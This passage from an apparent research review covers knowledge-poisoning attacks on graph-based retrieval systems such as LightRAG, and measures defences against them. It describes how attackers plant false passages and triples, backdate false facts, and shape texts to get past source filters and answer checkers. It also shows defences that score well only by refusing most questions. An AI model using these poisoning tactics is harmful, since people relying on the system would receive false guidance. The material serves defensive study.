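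Because every question faced both attacks, the passage attack's 33 successes and the graph attack's 22 can be paired:

| | Graph attack succeeded | Graph attack failed |
|---|---|---|
| Passage attack succeeded | 13 | 20 |
| Passage attack failed | 9 | 108 |

The 13 questions where both attacks worked and the 108 where neither did can't show which is better. He therefore used McNemar's test, which looks only at the other 29. If the attacks were equally good, each of these questions would be as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a coin. The probability that the graph attack would win at least the nine it did is

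p = Σ_{j=9}^{29} C(29, j) · 0.5^29 = 0.988

A small p would have supported He's prediction, but this one is close to 1. The probability that the passage attack would win 20 or more by luck is 3.1%. On its own, that would be modest evidence for the passage attack, but He ran seven main tests, and correcting for that number required the smallest p to be below 0.7%. He also hadn't set out to test that direction. Without the seven questions for which the graph attack couldn't be built, the passage attack leads 31 to 22, and the corresponding probability rises to 6.1%.

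The results vary somewhat between sessions. Restarting the system could by itself change the outcome for 8 of 72 questions. Such changes should help and hurt both attacks about equally, but they probably account for some of the 29 questions on which the attacks differed.

The comparison by He gave each question its own five passages, which made the methods equal in passages per question but removed GRAGPoison's main advantage. Five passages may also be too few for GRAGPoison, which normally uses three versions of each false claim and five supporting entities. A passage can contain several relations, so He's version may have included some of this material, but it had less room for repetition.

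He also checked whether the graph attack did better when the false relation involved an entity shared with another attacked question. The passage attack led 11 to 9 on those 60 questions and 20 to 13 on the other 83. The narrower gap is consistent with shared entities helping the graph attack, but the groups are too small to tell.

A per-question budget also doesn't show the total amount of planted text in the collection. Five passages for each of 75 questions make 375, next to 850 genuine chunks, so nearly a third of the collection was planted. Few attackers could add that much unnoticed. Accuracy on questions that weren't under attack fell by four percentage points, though that could be chance. He also prepared larger collections, where planted passages would have had to compete with more genuine text, but he didn't repeat the attacks on them.

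These results come from one version of LightRAG, with one DeepSeek model writing the answers. They show that a graph attack doesn't always beat a passage attack when both get the same number of passages, but they don't show which would succeed more often on Microsoft's GraphRAG or with another model. The success rates of 22% and 15% apply to questions whose answers mostly appear as exact numbers in official guidance, where a false number has to compete with a clear true one.

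The graph attack and the passage attack overlapped because LightRAG extracted relations from every planted passage in both. The passage attack added 7,186 relations that came entirely from planted text, more than the 6,416 from the graph attack. In a later run, He switched off graph retrieval so that LightRAG used only passages. On half of the questions, planted passages still lowered accuracy among the answers given from 92% to 71%, so the passage attack can work without the graph.

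The thesis also delivers both attacks as documents, so it doesn't test an attacker who writes triples directly into a finished graph. It isn't obvious what an equal budget would be for that attacker. If the count of 7,186 relations covers both halves of the benchmark, five passages added almost 50 relations per question, more than twice the 20 triples in Zhao and colleagues' attack, but an attacker who writes triples directly chooses every one of them.

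## What reduces the damage, and what it costs

Defenders can act when a fact enters the graph, when the system selects evidence for a question, or when the model writes its answer. Entry controls don't depend on how well a model judges evidence, but they protect only the routes into the graph that defenders have thought to guard. Later defences can catch false facts that came in by any route, but they require a way to identify which facts are false.

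### Controlling what enters the graph

The simplest defence is to remove write access from everyone who only needs to read. In the system that Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues attacked, agents shared a database connection that allowed both reading and writing, so anyone with an agent session could plant false entries. The database already offered read-only roles, and the researchers say switching to one typically takes a single change to the connection settings. Read-only access works the same way with every model and causes no false alarms. Its main drawback is that agents can no longer make legitimate updates unless the company builds a separate route for those updates.

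They report that this eliminates direct edits through the agent's connection. That follows from how database permissions work, so it hardly needs an experiment. The result doesn't cover edits made through administrators' accounts or by the programs that import data.

Giving agents read-only access would also have no effect on GRAGPoison or KEPo, which plant false source texts. The program that builds the graph has to be able to write to it, and it uses its own valid permissions to add false relations from a planted document. A general ban on writing isn't practical on Wikidata, which relies on public editing to stay up to date.

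A record of where each triple came from would help with both routes. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues propose that query results show who created each entry, when it last changed and which process changed it. They argue that this would have exposed all five of their attacks that added nodes, because the nodes came from interactive sessions rather than the normal import. A stronger version would attach a digital signature linking each entry to the event that created it, and the signature would no longer match if someone altered the entry without authorisation. They haven't built or tested either version. A signature can also prove only where a fact came from, so a false notice that went through the normal import would get a valid one.

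Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tested keeping older copies of the graph. Agents that saw the invented cleaning function was missing from an earlier copy flagged it as suspicious. The older copy didn't help against altered entries, because the models treated the change as an ordinary update. The researchers suggest checking whether a change in the graph has a matching change elsewhere, such as an edit to the program's actual code, but leave this for future work.

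Another option is to compare each new fact with the existing ones before storing it. *Write-Time Conflict Governance*, a 2026 preprint, describes a way to settle conflicts between relations by their dates and confidence levels. This suits facts that can have only one value, such as a date of birth. But if newer facts usually replace older ones, an attacker can give the false fact a later date, as KEPo does. If the graph usually keeps older facts, it will reject true changes, such as Croatia's switch to the euro.

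A conflict check also misses planted facts that don't conflict with anything, such as an extra language for Chile or the invented cleaning function.

Screening the source texts for signs of machine writing looks even less promising. Liang and colleagues scored genuine and planted texts by their perplexity to a language model. The score ranked a random planted text as more suspicious than a random genuine one 53% of the time when GPT-4o wrote the planted texts and 68% of the time when Llama did, compared with 50% for guessing. To catch 80% of the Llama texts, the filter would also have to flag 60% of the genuine ones.

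### Filtering the graph and the retrieved evidence

Once a false triple is in the graph, the system can still try to remove it before the model reads it. Noughabi, Zarrinkalam and Dehghantanha (2026), in *Defense Against Knowledge Poisoning Attack on GraphRAG*, place a guard between the retriever and the generator. The guard splits a multi-hop question into ordered subquestions, looks for inconsistencies at each hop, removes suspect entities and relations from the retrieved subgraph, and adds only the evidence needed to fill the gaps.

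To answer how to mitigate Stuxnet, the guard would first look up which technique the malware uses and then how to counter that technique. If the first hop returns both DLL injection and keylogging, the guard can check that relation before the false one leads to the wrong remedy. However, malware can use several techniques, so the guard may remove a true relation if it wrongly treats the two answers as conflicting.

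Noughabi and colleagues report that the guard recovers much of the performance lost to poisoning on multi-hop questions, with several GraphRAG configurations. It seems to work best against planted facts that compete with true ones. A false fact that fills a gap in the graph may create no inconsistency, and a one-hop question can't be split into subquestions. The subquestions also add work to every question, including the great majority that nobody has attacked.

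Other methods clean up mistakes that arise when a model builds a graph from text. *Less is More* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines two kinds of cleaning. The first merges duplicate entities, such as "LLM", "large language models" and the same term in Spanish. It groups likely matches, compares their vectors or those of their neighbours, and merges pairs whose similarity exceeds a threshold. In the second, a language model judges each triple and removes the low-quality ones.

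The cleaned graphs had about 40% fewer entities and relations, and four graph-based systems gave better answers with them on four sets of questions. However, the experiments dealt with redundancy and ordinary errors, not with an attacker. Merging duplicates might repair some of the damage from the attack by Wen and colleagues that splits one entity into several. But merging could also help the KEPo attack, which relies on the system connecting its false story to genuine entities.

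The judging model can reject nonsensical triples, but it has the same difficulty with plausible false facts as the model that writes the answer. It also has to process every triple in the graph, but this happens when the graph is built, so it doesn't slow down answers.

A third approach uses text when the graph gives no clear answer. Ma, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Worry About Quality*, present CS-RAG, which turns a question into a series of small searches, each with a known entity, a relation and an unknown to fill in. For each search, it collects nearby triples, keeps those whose relations match, and scores how well each one fits the question. It converts the scores into probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on that add up to 1, then calculates the effective number of candidates:

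N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

If one triple has a probability of 0.9 and two others have 0.05 each, N is about 1.2, which indicates a clear favourite. If all three are equally likely, N is 3. When N is above a set threshold, the system searches the source texts for that step instead of using any of these triples to choose its next hop.

Suppose the graph places Manchester, Massachusetts, in both the United States and the United Kingdom, and the two triples fit the question equally well. N is then 2, and the system may turn to the text, where it could find the right country. But the probabilities measure how well a triple fits the question, not whether it is true. If the planted triple fits much better than the true one, N will be close to 1, and the system will treat the false answer as clear.

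CS-RAG gives the final model the source passages for the selected triples. A false triple added directly to the graph has no source passage, so it could influence the search without the model reading the false claim. If the triple was instead extracted from a planted document, the model would receive the planted text.

Ma and colleagues report that CS-RAG's accuracy remains stable when they inject faults such as missing links and reversed meanings. They also report that it depends less on which model built the graph than other systems' accuracy does. LightRAG's F1 on HotpotQA, for example, was 4.8% with a graph built by a very small Qwen model and 28.2% with one built by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

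These tests do not show that either CS-RAG or Zheng and colleagues' cleaning method stops a deliberate attack. The earlier results for RoG showed that a system can handle random noise well and still be vulnerable to a few well-chosen false triples.

### Telling the model which evidence to trust

Liang and colleagues tested a simple credibility label against GRAGPoison. They added a sentence to each text in the collection rating its trustworthiness, 5 out of 5 for clean sources and 3 out of 5 for questionable ones. On the MuSiQue questions, the attack success rate fell from 89.2% to 45.7%.

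This is a large drop for one added sentence, but the attack still succeeded on almost half of the questions. The labels were correct because the researchers knew which texts they had planted. A real system would have to rate texts by their source's history or reputation, and would sometimes rate a false text highly or a true text poorly. Liang and colleagues don't report how the labels affect answers to ordinary questions. The labels also don't protect against an attacker who edits a trusted article, as in the attack by Wen and colleagues, because the false words get the article's good rating.

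Their other defences were much less effective. Rewording the user's question lowered GRAGPoison's success rate by at most 2.9 percentage points, since the new wording still led to the same entities and relations. Letting the model use more of its own knowledge lowered the rate by 0.9 to 5.8 points. They also generated three answers to each question and had a model look for disagreements in the reasoning. This stopped roughly 10% of the attacks on the geography and medical questions but didn't help with the cybersecurity ones, and it required generating at least three times as many answers.

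RobustRAG defends ordinary passage retrieval by having the model answer from each passage separately and then combining the answers, so a few false passages can't control the result. Liang and colleagues say this method doesn't transfer directly to GraphRAG, because its prompts mix several kinds of evidence that can't be cleanly separated.

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues let three models search the actual program code as well as the poisoned graph. The code showed that the invented cleaning function didn't exist. With the graph alone, all three models always accepted the false claim. With both tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted it in none of 10 trials, and GPT-5-mini in 2 of 8. Most often, the models pointed out the contradiction and recommended investigating it.

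The scoring makes Claude's result look slightly better than it was, because the researchers didn't count four mixed replies out of 10 as acceptances. Under the more lenient rule from their main experiment, Claude's acceptance rate could rise from 0% to as much as 40%, depending on what those replies contained. That would still be a large improvement on 100%.

The second source helped because it contradicted the graph directly. In the earlier test with work records, where the cleaning function was merely absent, the agent explained the absence away. A second source is most useful when it covers its subject completely, as a program's own code does. Few facts can be checked this way, and someone has to investigate each disagreement before the user gets an answer.

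### Warnings and accusations

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues found that general warnings had no measurable effect. They instructed models to verify every tool result and to treat outside data as possibly compromised. The models acknowledged these instructions in their reasoning but still accepted the planted claim. This may be because telling a model to verify a claim doesn't give it any means of doing so.

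The researchers also challenged the models after they had answered. In one version, they named the planted entry and asked whether an attacker could have injected it. In the other, they asked only whether any of the evidence might be unreliable, and they also tested this general question on genuine data. The figures for the specific question come from tests with the graph tool.

| Model | Specific question, planted data flagged | General question, planted data flagged | General question, genuine data flagged |
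|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.7% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 73.3% | 73.3% |

With the general question, each model flagged genuine data exactly as often as planted data. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers rely on a planted fact. At the same rates, GPT-5-mini would flag nearly all 10, but also about 957 of the other 990. Only about 1% of the flagged answers would rely on a planted fact, the same share as among all 1,000.

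A high detection rate is weak evidence when researchers don't count false alarms, because a model that always agrees that data might be forged would detect every forgery. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues give no false-alarm rate alongside the results for the specific question, so those results may reflect the same habit of agreeing. To ask the specific question, a defender must also already suspect the right entry, and could then just look it up. When the researchers pasted the evidence into the prompt, the specific question worked much less well for GPT-5-mini (43%) and Gemini (27%).

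### How a defence can score zero by refusing

A refusal causes a similar problem in the scoring. In the attack success rate, a system that gives no answer gets the same score as one that answers correctly. Here is how three systems might handle the same ten attacked questions:

| System | Correct | Attacker's answer | Other wrong answer | Refused | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 30% |
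| Refuses when unsure | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0% |
| Removes planted evidence | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Both defences reduce the attack success rate to zero, but out of ten questions, one answers two correctly and refuses the other eight, while the other answers nine correctly. Leaving refusals out of the accuracy calculation gives the first defence a score of 100% and the second 90%, even though the second is more useful.

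Refusing can still be the right choice, because an engineer who is told to check the official guidance on escape stairs is safer than one who is given a false width. But the system becomes less useful the more often it also refuses questions that nobody has attacked, so a fair test has to include refusals and accuracy on ordinary questions along with the attack success rate.

### Three defences in eight combinations

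He measured all of these on the LightRAG system for building regulations, using the graph attack on 72 questions and leaving another 78 alone. There were three defences, which He switched on and off in every combination:

- Source filtering compares each passage's file with a list of approved documents and their digital fingerprints. Approved passages get a trust score of 2 and unlisted ones −1, which pushes unlisted passages too far down the ranking to reach the model.
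- Graph checking compares numbers in the graph with a table of 145 values taken from the official guidance, and removes relations that contradict it.
- Answer checking uses a separate language model to test whether the cited evidence supports each sentence of the answer. If it doesn't, the system withholds the answer and advises the user to consult the original text.

The table gives percentages of all answers over three runs, with refusals counted as wrong. The last column is calculated from the totals in the thesis.

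| Defences in use | Attack success rate | Attacked questions refused | Attacked questions correct | Other questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7 | 0.0 | 42.1 | 87.6 |
| Source | 2.3 | 0.0 | 85.6 | 92.7 |
| Graph | 16.7 | 0.0 | 44.9 | 87.2 |
| Source and graph | 1.9 | 0.9 | 84.3 | 89.3 |
| Answer | 4.6 | 72.2 | 4.6 | 19.7 |
| Source and answer | 0.0 | 76.9 | 19.4 | 32.5 |
| Graph and answer | 4.6 | 68.5 | 6.9 | 20.5 |
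| All three | 0.0 | 79.6 | 16.7 | 26.1 |

Before the attacks, He set a target for the defences of cutting the attack success rate to no more than half its undefended level. Six of the seven combinations met it. The four with answer checking did so by refusing 69% to 80% of the attacked questions, and they gave far fewer correct answers than the system with no defence. They were also nearly useless for ordinary questions, where accuracy, scored by the majority of three runs, fell from 90% to as low as 15%.

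Answer checking never found a contradiction in this test. It withheld answers only because it couldn't confirm a sentence. LightRAG cites whole files rather than the exact passages it used, so the checking model had to compare each sentence with many unrelated pieces of text. The result is strong evidence against this implementation, but a checker given only the relevant passage might withhold answers much less often.

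Checking the graph against a table of correct values had no measurable effect. The table covered only about half of the questions, and the attacker mostly claimed that a different rule applied rather than contradicting the official numbers, which a list of correct values can't detect. The planted passages still reached the model because this defence removes relations from the graph but leaves the source text in place.

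Source filtering doubled the share of attacked questions that the system answered correctly, and the system refused none of them. In one run with all the defences on, the search still found about 55 planted passages per question, but none of the 2,876 passages that reached the model came from the 360 planted documents. The filter removed the planted documents because they weren't on the approved list. It doesn't check whether claims are true, so it would also have removed a true document that wasn't on the list.

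Filtering by source can't change the ranking in a collection of only approved documents, since every passage has the same trust score. In the main setting, He found no loss of accuracy on such a collection. The filter also penalises passages that only one of LightRAG's search methods finds, and this penalty is more sensitive to the setup. When He changed which graph search the filter used for the comparison, accuracy on ordinary questions dropped by 32 points.

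A source list should make answers less accurate when someone adds a genuine document without approving it. He tested this with an official 2026 amendment and 20 questions that depended on it. The system answered 3 correctly when the amendment was missing from the collection, 17 when it was present but unapproved, and 16 when it was approved. Filtering didn't lower the score only because the amendment's wording still reached the model through LightRAG's entity and relation descriptions, which the filter doesn't check.

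With source filtering on, either alone or with graph checking, the attack still succeeded in nine answers, none of which cited a planted passage. He examined everything the model received for two such questions in a later run and found the false claim in the graph descriptions every time. To keep false claims out of these descriptions, a company has to approve documents before LightRAG extracts anything from them. Genuine amendments would then be unavailable until someone approved them, a drawback that did not appear in the test.

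The defences also interfered with one another. Source filtering raised the share of correct answers to attacked questions by 44 percentage points on its own, but by only 15 when answer checking was already on. Adding answer checking to source filtering cut the attack success rate from 2.3% to zero, but it also cut correct answers from 86% to 19%. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues recommend using several defences together. That makes sense when each one blocks a different route of attack, but adding another defence won't necessarily improve a company's system.

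### Attackers who know the defence

Most of these results come from tests in which the attacker didn't adapt to the defence. Liang and colleagues, for example, designed GRAGPoison before they added their labels. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues discuss but didn't test an attacker who plants both a false entry in the graph and a matching file in the program code. This attacker would need permission to change the code and would have to get the file past human reviewers and automatic checks.

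All three LightRAG defences were tested against an attacker who knew how they worked. One set of planted texts was written to look more relevant and less unusual to the source filter. Another set falsified a quantity that wasn't in the table of official values. A third put the false claim next to a sentence that supported it, so that it would pass the answer checker.

Against the undefended system, the three variants succeeded 12.0%, 0.5% and 8.8% of the time, all below the original attack's 15.7%. The 0.5% rate is partly because the attacker could write texts of that kind for only 32 of the 72 questions. With all three defences on, source filtering removed every planted passage before the other two could have any effect. This filter checks where a document came from, so better wording was unlikely to help.

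He then repeated the test with answer checking as the only defense. The system answered 5 of 213 attempts with the original texts and 17 with texts designed to satisfy the checker. But it also answered 18 with texts designed for the source filter, which was switched off, so the increase can't be attributed to designing texts for the checker. He had planned for the attacker to query the checker and revise the text after each rejection, but never connected that loop, so each text was a single attempt. He acknowledges that the result doesn't demonstrate robustness.

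Repeated attempts could make these defences much less effective. In a 2026 study of ordinary passage retrieval, a ranking model trained on clean data suppressed planted texts until the attacker changed about 1% of their characters and recovered most of the original success rate. Against LightRAG, the obvious next attempt would be to write a text whose false claim survives in the entity descriptions, which none of the three defences would check.
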